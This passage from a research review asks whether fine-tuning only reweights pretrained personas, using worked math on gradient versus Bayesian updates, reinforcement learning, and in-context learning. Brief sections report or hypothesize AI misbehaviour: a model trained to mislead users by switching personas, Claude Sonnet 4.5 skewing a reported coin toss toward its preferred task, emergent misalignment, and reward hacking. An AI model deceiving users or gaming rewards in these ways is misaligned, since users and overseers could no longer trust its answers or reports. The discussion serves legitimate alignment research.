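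Changes within the personas can have a larger effect than changes in their weights. Suppose a model has two equally probable personas, one that gives polite answers 90% of the time and one that does so 30% of the time, for an overall rate of 60%. A reward for politeness then multiplies the odds of a polite answer by 10, which raises the overall rate to 94%. The more polite persona's weight goes from 0.50 to 0.71, which on its own would raise the rate only to 73%. The rest of the increase comes mainly from the less polite persona, which now gives polite answers 81% of the time. A defender of reweighting could divide that persona into finer ones, some of them polite, but any change counts as reweighting if the divisions are fine enough.

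Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why the average reward in one set of experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and that it gives little guidance on how to set up a training run. A real run also may not reach the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence.

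*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) extends the correspondence to supervised fine-tuning and in-context learning, but only for the objectives and the general form of the updates. The restriction is needed because methods with the same target posterior can take quite different steps toward it, as Fan's tests on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, show. Fan measured the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) between weight updates in the model's last two layers. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, had a similarity of 1.000 when the sampled answers stayed close to the reference model, but only 0.11 to 0.36 when they did not. Supervised fine-tuning with examples weighted by reward has the same ideal result as KL-penalized reinforcement learning, yet its similarity to GRPO was only 0.1 to 0.2 even when the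 answers stayed close.

### What a gradient step does to a rare concept

A commenter in an online discussion, *What is a good mathematical framing for ‘personas’?*, describes the idea that gradient descent approximates Bayesian learning as "strongly suspected (but not yet proven)". A small model shows where the resemblance holds and where it fails. Take a mixture of concepts whose predictions are fixed and whose weights are adjustable, with one parameter $\theta_c$ per concept:

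$$p(x) = \sum_c w_c\, p(x \mid c), \qquad w_c = \frac{e^{\theta_c}}{\sum_k e^{\theta_k}}.$$

This way of turning free parameters into probabilities is the softmax function. Training raises $\log p(x)$ on each example by moving every parameter along its gradient, which is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial \theta_c} = \frac{w_c\, p(x \mid c)}{p(x)} - w_c = \underbrace{p(c \mid x)}_{\text{posterior}} - \underbrace{w_c}_{\text{prior}}.$$

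The parameter rises when the example makes the concept more probable, falls when the example makes the concept less probable, and does not change when the example is uninformative. To that extent, gradient descent uses training data as evidence.

The size of the step differs from the Bayesian update. In the worked example, the target has a prior of 0.001, and each example is three times as likely under the target as under the alternative. The posterior after one example is 0.003, so the target's parameter rises by about 0.002 times the learning rate. The alternative's parameter falls by the same amount, so the log-odds rise by 0.004 times the learning rate, whereas Bayes' rule raises them by log 3, or 1.1.

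The discrepancy comes from the factor $w_c$ in the gradient. A concept with almost no weight contributes almost nothing to the forecast, so small changes to its parameter hardly affect the loss. In the following table, the learning rate is 1 and the examples are all alike. The rows for the natural gradient use a modified method explained below.

| Update rule | Prior of target | Change in log-odds from the first example | Examples needed to pass even odds |
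|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 7 |
| Bayes' rule | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 13 |
| Plain gradient | 1 in 1,000 | 0.004 | about 260 |
| Plain gradient | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000004 | about 250,000 |
| Natural gradient | 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Natural gradient | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 8 |

When the target is a thousand times rarer, a Bayesian learner needs six more examples, but plain gradient descent needs about a thousand times as many. A higher learning rate does not solve this. A rate of 275 would match Bayes' rule at a prior of 1 in 1,000, but it would be far too low at 1 in 1,000,000 and far too high at even odds, where a single example would move the log-odds by about 138.

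Reinforcement learning has the same problem. The KL-penalized optimum may be a posterior, but gradient steps can be very slow to reach it. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the gradient for a softmax over actions includes each action's probability multiplied by its advantage, meaning how much better it is than average. Even with exact gradients, according to *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026), such training can take exponential time to leave a bad action that has nearly all the probability. In practice, the algorithm may also have nothing to reinforce. In one of Fan's runs on math problems, this was true of 99.2% of the groups of sampled answers, because every answer in the group got the same reward.

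### What a natural gradient changes

The plain gradient is the steepest direction when distance means change in the parameters. The natural gradient measures distance by how much the probability distribution changes, using a quantity called the Fisher matrix. For the concept weights in this mixture, the correction amounts to dividing by $w_c$, and the step for each concept becomes

$$\frac{p(c \mid x) - w_c}{w_c} = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)} - 1.$$

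The target is no longer penalized for being rare, and its log-odds now rise by 2.0 on the first example for any small prior. This is more than Bayes' rule gives, because the step is roughly the likelihood ratio minus one, whereas Bayes' rule uses the logarithm of the ratio. The two nearly agree when the evidence is weak. For a ratio of 1.05, the step is 0.050 and Bayes' rule gives 0.049.

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) gives a similar result for a learner that is uncertain about the mixture weights themselves. One step of mirror descent, which is closely related to natural gradient descent, matches the Bayesian estimate to first order when the learning rate is suitable.

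An exact match requires a different objective as well. Khan (2025), in *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes*, uses the fact that Bayes' posterior is the distribution $q$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim q}[-\log p(x \mid c)] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $p$ is the prior. This is KL-penalized reinforcement learning with concepts in place of answers, the log-likelihood as the reward, and $\beta = 1$. Khan proves that for a class of convenient models, which includes a finite list of concepts, one natural-gradient step with a learning rate of 1 lands exactly on the posterior. The objective averages the logarithms of the likelihoods, whereas ordinary training takes the logarithm of the average.

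The same mathematics describes natural selection. In the replicator equation, a type's share of the population grows when its fitness is above average. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) shows that Bayesian updating has this form, with hypotheses as the types and likelihood as fitness. A type with three times the average fitness triples its share in a generation, however rare it is. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) notes that some cases of the replicator equation are natural-gradient descent, which in those cases links Bayesian updating to gradient-based training.

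Real fine-tuning falls between these cases. Developers commonly use an optimizer such as Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. In the small mixture, that would remove much of the disadvantage of rare concepts, because a steady small gradient would produce the same step as a steady large one. But a network has no separate parameter for each concept's weight.

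Fine-tuning can also change what the concepts predict, and in the small model this counts against the reweighting view. Suppose the alternative's probability of 0.3 for the observed answer is also trainable, through its own logistic parameter. Statisticians call a component's posterior its responsibility for an example, and *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) explains how classical fitting methods adjust each component in proportion to its responsibility. Gradient descent does the same. The alternative's responsibility is 0.997, so the gradient on its parameter is 0.997 × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.70, which is about 350 times the gradient on the target's weight. Plain gradient descent would therefore mostly change the dominant concept's predictions until they matched the new answers, with little change to the rare concept's weight.

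A defender can reply that some changes to a trained network are much easier to make than others. One shift in its activations might change the persona in every context, whereas rewriting a persona's content would take separate changes for each kind of question. Training on varied examples would then strengthen that shared shift. This is plausible, and experiments with persona vectors (directions in a model's activations that track traits) give it some support. But it is a hypothesis about how networks store personas, and it does not follow from Bayes' rule.

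Gradient descent and Bayes' rule can also give different results. If 30% of the fine-tuning documents clearly come from one concept and the rest from another, gradient descent settles at weights of 0.3 and 0.7, where the average gradient is zero. If we assume that a single persona wrote every document, Bayes' rule would instead shift probability toward the persona that best fits the whole collection. The persona selection model combines the two. It treats training episodes as evidence about one character, the Assistant, but predicts a distribution over personas at the end of training.

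### What the account predicts

If training changes only the prior, it should shift the log-odds by a fixed amount, which demonstrations must then offset with the same amount of evidence. In the worked example, making the prior a thousand times smaller added 6.3 demonstrations to the number needed. If each demonstration carried half as much evidence, the same shift should add 12.6.

Fan discusses a finding that complicates this trade-off. DeepSeek-R1's developers reported that demonstrations often failed to improve the performance of this reasoning model, which was trained heavily with reinforcement learning, and could make it worse. Fan attributes this to training on prompts without demonstrations, which left prompts that contain them as unfamiliar input. If Fan is right, training changed how the model uses evidence as well as its prior.

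Pure reweighting also implies that fine-tuning leaves the knowledge within each concept intact. Once a prompt contains enough demonstrations to bring back a suppressed concept, the model should perform the corresponding task as well as it did before fine-tuning.

The more direct evidence on this is mixed. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations, and found that base models encode emotion as well as their instruction-tuned versions do. Later training rearranged an encoding that already existed. That fits the persona selection model, but results from an emotion probe are weak evidence about whether a whole persona still makes the same predictions.

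*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) comes closer to testing that. The researchers had models answer questionnaires while playing a range of personas, and compared the models before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on harmful data, and after harmless fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning seemed to make the personas' answers more binary and less nuanced. A change in the Assistant's default character should matter little when the prompt specifies the persona, so the less nuanced answers suggest that the training also damaged the model's ability to tell characters apart.

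## The view that fine-tuning does more than reweight

Under Bayes' rule, a prompt can only multiply the prior by the likelihood of some text, which limits the targets it can reach. Changing the weights has no such limit, so the strongest case against pure reweighting is based on how training reaches targets that no prompt can reach.

### What a prompt cannot reach

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, asked when a prefix, a passage placed before the input, can make a pretrained Bayesian predictor perform as well on a target as one built for it. A prefix can do this if the target is a single task with a nonzero prior, because enough text typical of the task drives the posterior toward it. It may fail if the target is a mixture of several tasks or requires behavior unlike that of any pretraining task.

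A coin example shows why it is difficult to match a mixture of tasks with a prefix. Suppose the pretraining coins' chances of heads were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the target coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 20% of the time or one that lands heads 80% of the time. The right forecast for heads is 0.5 before any toss and 0.68 after one head. A prefix of three heads and three tails gets the first forecast right, but it concentrates the posterior around a fair coin, so one more head raises the forecast only to about 0.56. A lopsided prefix would favor one of the two coins. No prefix can produce a posterior with two peaks, because the prior is flat and the likelihood of any series of tosses has a single peak.

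Genewein and colleagues pretrained a small transformer and an LSTM on such coins, then adapted them either to a single 20% coin or to the two-coin mixture. They used prefixes of ordinary tosses and "soft" prefixes, made of freely adjustable vectors that need not match any token. For the single coin, a soft prefix of six vectors gave optimal forecasts, but the best series of six tosses did not. For the mixture, no prefix gave optimal forecasts, and lengthening the soft ones to 25 vectors didn't help. Tuning all the weights did produce optimal forecasts.

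This result shows a difference between prompting and training, but it doesn't show that training does more than reweight. Moving from a flat prior to one with all its weight at 20% and 80% changes only the prior, and each coin's chance of landing heads stays the same. Weight tuning succeeds because it can give the prior any shape.

The limit on mixtures also has exceptions. If pretraining had used only two coins, a balanced prefix would leave both plausible. Solomonoff's predictor has a prior that covers all programs, so a long enough prompt can steer it close to any computable target. A language model may be more like Solomonoff's predictor than like the coin networks, since a user can describe the two coins in words.

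The limit on novel tasks is more damaging to the reweighting view, because no choice of weights helps if every available task gives the wrong behavior. But it is hard to show that a task is novel. Genewein and colleagues note that a coin bias doesn't count as novel just because it happened not to come up in pretraining, and that novelty is even harder to judge for a large language model. They cite Petrov and colleagues (2024), who found that tuned prefixes can bring out a model's existing skills but may not teach tasks that require new patterns of attention.

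### A direction missing from the prior

*Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* makes the idea of a missing task exact. A task is a vector $\theta$, and the answer to an input $x$ is $x^\top\theta$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Pretraining supplies a normal prior with mean $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Given demonstrations with inputs $X$ and answers $Y$, the Bayesian estimate is

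$$\theta_{\text{ICL}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \Sigma X^\top (X \Sigma X^\top + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(Y - X\theta_{\text{pre}}).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ multiplies the whole correction. If the prior has no variance in some direction, the estimate never moves in that direction, whatever the demonstrations contain. Fine-tuning instead chooses the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\lVert Y - X\theta\rVert^2 + \lambda\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{pre}})^\top \Sigma^{\dagger} (\theta-\theta_{\text{pre}}),$$

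where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull toward the pretrained model. The pseudo-inverse $\Sigma^{\dagger}$ inverts $\Sigma$ in the directions where it has variance and is zero in the others.

In a two-dimensional example, the prior has mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in the first direction and 0 in the second. The true task is (2, 3), $\sigma^2$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, and for simplicity the noise in the examples averages out.

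| Examples in each direction | In-context estimate | Fine-tuned estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0) | (1.00, 3) |
| 4 | (1.60, 0) | (1.60, 3) |
| 99 | (1.98, 0) | (1.98, 3) |

This freedom hurts fine-tuning when there are too few examples for the noise to average out. With $s$ examples in the uncovered direction, its expected squared error there is $2\sigma^2/s$, or 0.5 for four examples when $\sigma^2 = 1$. In-context learning has a fixed error equal to the variance of real tasks in that direction, so it does better with four examples if this variance is below 0.5. In experiments with GPT-2 on linear regression, in-context error also leveled off, at a higher value when more dimensions were uncovered, and which method did better depended on the number of examples.

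But the mathematical result partly follows from how the model defines fine-tuning. A tiny prior variance should mean a heavy penalty. With a variance of 0.001 in the second direction, the penalty factor is 1,000, and four examples would move the fine-tuned estimate only to 0.012. When the variance is exactly zero, however, the pseudo-inverse makes the penalty zero. The model therefore assumes that fine-tuning can move the estimate freely where the prior has no support. This may well be true of real networks, but testing it requires training them.

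### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The format for calling software tools is only a modest example of something that fine-tuning adds, since describing the format in the prompt can often produce the same behavior. Chess and Go are better examples. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random initial weights have reached superhuman strength at both games through reinforcement learning alone, with no prior from pretraining to reweight. They also cite conflicting evidence on language models. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seem to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch.

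Most of the dispute is about reasoning and centers on pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up when it gets enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern on math benchmarks. The trained models led at small $k$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds, apparently because training had made some rare solutions even less likely.

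One objection is that a base model with hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer as correct only if its reasoning is also correct, and by that measure the gains from training hold at every $k$. Another objection is that the training runs were too short. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes the ProRL study, which argues that prolonged training enables a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) still concludes that the current training recipe mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve.

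Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. Qu taught three small language models to rotate a string of digits and to change its first digit. Some copies of the models also trained on 100 or 300 examples that combined the two operations. Every copy in the table below could perform each operation alone almost perfectly. Qu then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them, rewarding only fully correct solutions to combined problems.

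| Model | Combined examples | Pass@64 before | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18% | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 7% | 32% |

The two Qwen models knew both operations but still failed, because they never produced a success to reinforce. Qu checked the logs for Gemma, an apparent exception, and found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began. Such rare early successes may also explain why other experiments conflict. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only practiced separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended combinations from two parts to as many as five,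 but it failed when the earlier training contained no combinations.

A defender of reweighting can say that Gemma already had the combined skill but had a very low probability of using it. Pass@64 can't rule this out, since a solution with a probability of 1 in 1,000 turns up in only about 6% of batches of 64 attempts. But a skill that rare has no practical use, and after training the model applied it to half of a set of new problems. The two sides agree on what happened, so their dispute is over whether to call it a new ability.

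The evidence from models that use tools is similar. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 questions that require a search whose result determines the next search. With 64 attempts at each question, the starting model solved 77 and the reinforcement-trained model solved 81. Training gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence of new ability. There is a clearer difference between the reinforcement-trained model and one given supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training questions. The supervised model solved 73, missing nine that the reinforcement-trained model solved and solving only one that the latter missed. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what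 the model can do, but they explain this as a reweighting of the model's existing strategies.

Reinforcement learning seems able to turn a very rare success into a dependable skill, but it stalls when there are no successes. The reweighting view predicts roughly this pattern. However, the experiments by Qu and by Zhai and colleagues used small models and brief training, so they are a poor guide to the largest training runs.

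### How much of an assistant is the Assistant

A model could gain skills from training and still use them only in character. How complete the persona selection model is depends on whether anything besides the Assistant steers the system. Marks and colleagues describe two extremes. In one, the language model is an agent with its own goals that plays the Assistant like an actor and could drop the role. In the other, which pure reweighting implies, the network is a neutral simulator, and all goal-directed behavior comes from the characters it simulates.

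Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which training builds a mechanism for choosing personas. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system still misleads its users even though neither persona lies.

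A new prior cannot produce that switch. A question about the Olympics is about as likely to come up in a conversation with Alice as in one with Bob, so a single prior would give Bob nearly the same weight on every topic. Fine-tuning would have to make the weights depend on the prompt in a way that pretraining did not. The pure reweighting account would then be false, even though both personas' predictions were unchanged.

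The available evidence counts against both extremes. Outside the dialogue format, fine-tuned models mostly continue text as base models do, with no sign of goals of their own. But Marks and colleagues found an exception when they wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it tends to prefer if a coin lands heads, and one it tends to avoid if the coin lands tails. Completing the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias toward the preferred task appeared across many variants, while the base model usually gave the two outcomes about even odds. Since the user is reporting the toss, a change confined to the Assistant's character should not have affected the odds. The Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, or the model may have learned to predict that events turn out as the Assistant would prefer.

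Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found internal features specific to fine-tuned models, though in one study these features made up less than 1% of the total. They conclude that it is "somewhat too strong" to equate fine-tuning with conditioning, as the reweighting view does.

Critics expect the reweighting account to become even less accurate with heavier reinforcement learning. *How does reinforcement learning affect models*, an online post, points out that strong training can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read, which would be unexpected if training only chose among human-like characters. In the discussion of another post, *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), a critic argues that some samples of reasoning will by chance be better than anything a person would write. According to the critic, the parts of the network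 that predict human writing contribute little to those samples, so rewarding the samples strengthens other parts. Another participant replies that the new circuits improve reasoning without supplying goals, because training still rewards the model for doing what the prompt asks. The participant says reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend, may be an exception.

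Both the mechanism and the reply are conjectures. Marks and colleagues share some of the worry, and expect much larger training runs to create more opportunities for goals that belong to no persona. Their impression, which they did not test by measurement, is that the theory did not become a worse guide during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

### Whether "the Assistant now knows this" is an explanation

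The persona selection model treats new skills, such as the tool-call format, as things the Assistant now knows. Without some restriction, this kind of explanation would fit any result, since even a system that acquired alien goals could be described as one whose Assistant now has alien goals.

The theory still makes some testable predictions if training can freely add abilities but must draw goals and traits from characters in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behavior to come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment, so a stable goal unlike that of any character in that text would count against their view.

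Skills and traits are hard to tell apart, though. Qu describes work by Gandhi and colleagues (2025) in which models gained less from reinforcement learning if they lacked habits such as checking an answer and backtracking after a mistake. Checking an answer is a skill, but it is also a sign of carefulness, which is a trait, and the theory leaves open which description applies.

Reweighting also makes it too easy to explain results afterward. Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave broadly, supposedly because malicious people are more likely to write such code. If the model had stayed well behaved, someone could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. The log-odds formula partly answers this objection, because the probability of a malicious author should rise if malicious people are more likely than others to write the code, however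 rare they are. But researchers need to estimate how much more likely before they see the result.

Qu's protocol takes every measurement of the base model before training. Researchers could test personas similarly by prompting the base model to play many characters, recording what each one predicts, and then trying to reproduce the fine-tuned model's answers as a weighted mixture of those predictions. If one set of weights worked across prompts, that would support reweighting. If the weights had to change with the topic, that would suggest a learned switch like the one between Alice and Bob. If no weights worked, training would probably have changed the characters themselves.

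## The view that in-context learning is not inference over tasks

The Bayesian account could be right about prompts whatever fine-tuning does, but researchers have raised two objections to it there too. Some propose another algorithm, in which the network fits a small model to the demonstrations, or copies from them, without choosing among stored tasks. Others dispute that networks forecast as the account says, because they have trained networks that solve new tasks better than a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the training tasks. The first objection could hold without the second because, as with the urn and the coin, a network could run one of the rival algorithms and still forecast as Bayes' rule requires.

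### Gradient descent inside the network

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a transformer's layers train a small model on the demonstrations, and that this model exists only in the network's activations.

Their main case is linear regression. Each demonstration pairs an input vector $x_i$ with an answer $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and the task is the unknown vector $w$. Start from a guess of zero and take one gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, on the average squared error over $N$ demonstrations (halved, by convention). The new guess and its forecast for a query $x_q$ are

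$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i, \qquad \hat y_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

The forecast adds up the known answers, each weighted by how well its input lines up with the query. Attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer, can compute exactly this sum. An attention layer derives a key, a value and a query vector from each token, then adds up the values, weighted by the match between their keys and the current query. Write a demonstration as the token $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$ and the query as $e_q = (x_q, 0)$, and choose

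$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P = -\frac{\eta}{N} I.$$

The layer then updates every token by

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_V e_i)\,(W_K e_i)^\top (W_Q e_j) = e_j - (0,\; \Delta w \cdot x_j).$$

The query token becomes $(x_q, -\hat y_q)$, and the output layer only flips the sign. Each demonstration now holds $y_i - \Delta w \cdot x_i$, the error that remains after the step, so another layer of the same kind performs the next step.

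For example, let the true rule be $w = (2, 3)$, with the demonstrations $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(1,1) \to 5$ and $\eta/N = 0.5$. One step gives the guess (3.5, 2.5), five steps give (2.28, 2.56) and twenty give (2.01, 2.98). Now compare the Bayesian estimate for a normal prior of variance $\tau^2$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, which is ridge regression:

$$\hat w = \Bigl(X^\top X + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2} I\Bigr)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

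A single gradient step yields only a multiple of $X^\top y$. It leaves out the inverse matrix, which corrects for overlap between the inputs, but further steps gradually approximate that correction. Gradient descent is therefore one way to approximate the Bayesian answer, though a network with few layers has to stop after a few steps.

To see whether training finds this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer on random ten-dimensional tasks with ten demonstrations each. Its predictions nearly matched those of one well-tuned gradient step. After a rescaling, its weights were also so close to the constructed ones that averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. When they enlarged the inputs beyond the training range, the layer's error grew just as gradient descent's did. The gradient account predicts this failure, but the Bayesian account does not. Ten noiseless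 examples almost always determine a ten-dimensional rule, whatever their scale, so an exact Bayesian predictor would have remained accurate.

The match with gradient descent is weaker in more realistic networks. Networks with two or five layers outperform the same number of plain gradient steps, so von Oswald and colleagues compared them with a modified method that also transforms the inputs at each step. These experiments used a simplified "linear" attention, and the fit was worse with standard attention. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that, instead of gradient descent, trained transformers implement a second-order method, which takes the curvature of the loss into account.

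### What larger networks compute

The dispute over which method the network uses matters less for its predictions, because good methods converge on the same answer. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared trained transformers with several textbook predictors on eight-dimensional regression. With noiseless data, a 16-layer network agreed with ordinary least squares to within a squared difference of 0.01, even with fewer than eight demonstrations, when many rules fit. In those cases, the network's predictions matched the rule with the smallest weights, which a normal prior centered on zero favors.

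With noisy data, the Bayesian account predicts a specific strength for the ridge correction, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. Akyürek and colleagues varied both variances, and for every combination the best-fitting ridge predictor had that strength.

Without noise, the Bayesian answer is ordinary least squares, but only networks with eight or more layers matched it. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and a one-layer network came closest to a single gradient step, although not very close. A Bayesian description therefore summarizes well what large networks do on this problem, but explaining what small networks do requires an account of the algorithm.

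Akyürek and colleagues also looked for the algorithm directly. They proved that a transformer can compute ridge regression without gradient descent, by updating the inverse matrix one demonstration at a time. With probes, they recovered $X^\top y$ from about the seventh layer of a trained network and the estimated rule from about the twelfth. One would expect this order from a real calculation, but gradient descent and direct ridge regression both use $X^\top y$, so the probe results don't show which method the network uses. The construction for direct ridge regression also needs an internal width that grows with the square of the dimension. Trained networks came close to ridge regression with widths of 16 and 32 for problems of 8 and 16 dimensions respectively, so they had evidently found a method that needs less width.

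### Copying from earlier in the prompt

Regression is very different from text, and the best-known mechanism in language models is simpler. An attention head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If "Mahatma Gandhi" appeared earlier in a prompt, an induction head that reaches "Mahatma" again makes "Gandhi" more likely.

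The simplest version uses two attention heads in different layers. One copies information about each token into the position after it. The other, the induction head, can then attend to positions just after earlier occurrences of the current token and copy the tokens there. This works on random tokens, so it doesn't require stored knowledge of which tokens tend to follow which. Olsson and colleagues hypothesize that large models also have looser versions, which match *similar* items, and that these account for most in-context learning. Given a list of questions and answers, such a head would copy the answers to the questions most like the current one.

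Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In the 34 transformers they followed through training, much of this ability appeared during a short early phase, when induction heads also formed. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when in-context learning improved. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They describe the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models built only from attention, but only correlational for large models.

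*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal test and reports that, without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on an artificial sequence task. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than it did with them. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The task rewards detecting the kind of pattern that induction heads detect, so the result is better evidence of what these heads can do than of how much they contribute to in-context learning in general.

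The gradient account and the induction account overlap. Von Oswald and colleagues had put each input and its answer into a single token, unlike in ordinary text. When they used separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to copy neighboring tokens together in its first layer and to take one gradient step in its second. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in a minimal setting that the training time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, a relationship that Bayes' rule does not predict.

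Copying can also produce smooth learning curves without any prior over tasks. In a simple model, each demonstration shows one of many question types with its correct answer, and the head succeeds whenever the current type has already appeared. Let the type of rank $r$ occur with probability $p_r = C r^{-a}$, where $a > 1$, so that a few types are common and most are rare. The chance that $n$ demonstrations do not include the type needed next is

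$$\sum_r p_r\,(1-p_r)^n \;\approx\; k\, n^{-(1-1/a)},$$

with $k$ a constant. This is a power law in the number of demonstrations. For $a = 2$ the chance is about $0.69/\sqrt{n}$, or 14% after 25 demonstrations, 7% after 100 and 3.5% after 400. If each miss costs a fixed amount of NLL and each hit costs nothing, the average NLL follows the same curve.

Inference over a short list of tasks gives a different curve. In the earlier example with two candidate tasks, once the target dominates, the alternative's weight falls to about a third of its value with each demonstration, which is faster than any power law. But a Bayesian can get a power law by assuming a continuous range of tasks. For a coin with a uniformly distributed bias, the predicted probability of tails after $n$ heads in a row is $1/(n+2)$. A power-law curve in a real language model would therefore be stronger evidence against a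 short list of tasks than against Bayes' rule.

### When the training tasks are too many to memorize

A more direct challenge comes from tasks absent from the training data. The GINC networks failed on such tasks, but they had been trained on only five concepts. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks from a handful to about a million.

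They drew $D$ regression rules $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(D)}$ from an eight-dimensional normal distribution and used only those rules in training, with fresh inputs and noise each time. A prompt held up to 16 examples. The predictor with the lowest possible training loss is the Bayesian one that treats these rules as the only candidates:

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \pi_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad \pi_i \propto \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \bigl(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\bigr)^2\Bigr).$$

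The predictions of a Bayesian predictor with a fixed list of training rules can only be weighted averages of those rules. Ridge regression does better on new rules from the same normal distribution, but slightly worse on the training rules, because it doesn't use the list.

With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer closely tracked the Bayesian predictor for the list and did poorly on new rules. With more rules, it began to beat that predictor on new rules, but its training loss was above the minimum. The effect of further training reversed between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ rules (16,384 and 32,768). More sequences per rule moved the transformer toward the Bayesian predictor for the list below that threshold, but toward ridge regression above it, where the transformer solved new rules almost optimally.

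Too little practice with each rule doesn't explain why the transformer failed to learn the list. In the basic runs, it trained on 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 for each of 32,768 rules. Raventós and colleagues also trained a smaller network, which had a lower threshold, for four times as long, and its threshold didn't change. Blurred memory of the rules doesn't explain the result either. When they replaced each rule in the Bayesian predictor's list with a small cloud of similar rules and chose the best cloud size, the transformer still did better than the predictor.

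The threshold also grew slowly with dimension, from roughly $2^{14}$ rules in 8 dimensions to $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32, whereas the number of rules needed to cover the space grows exponentially. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the pretraining tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning.

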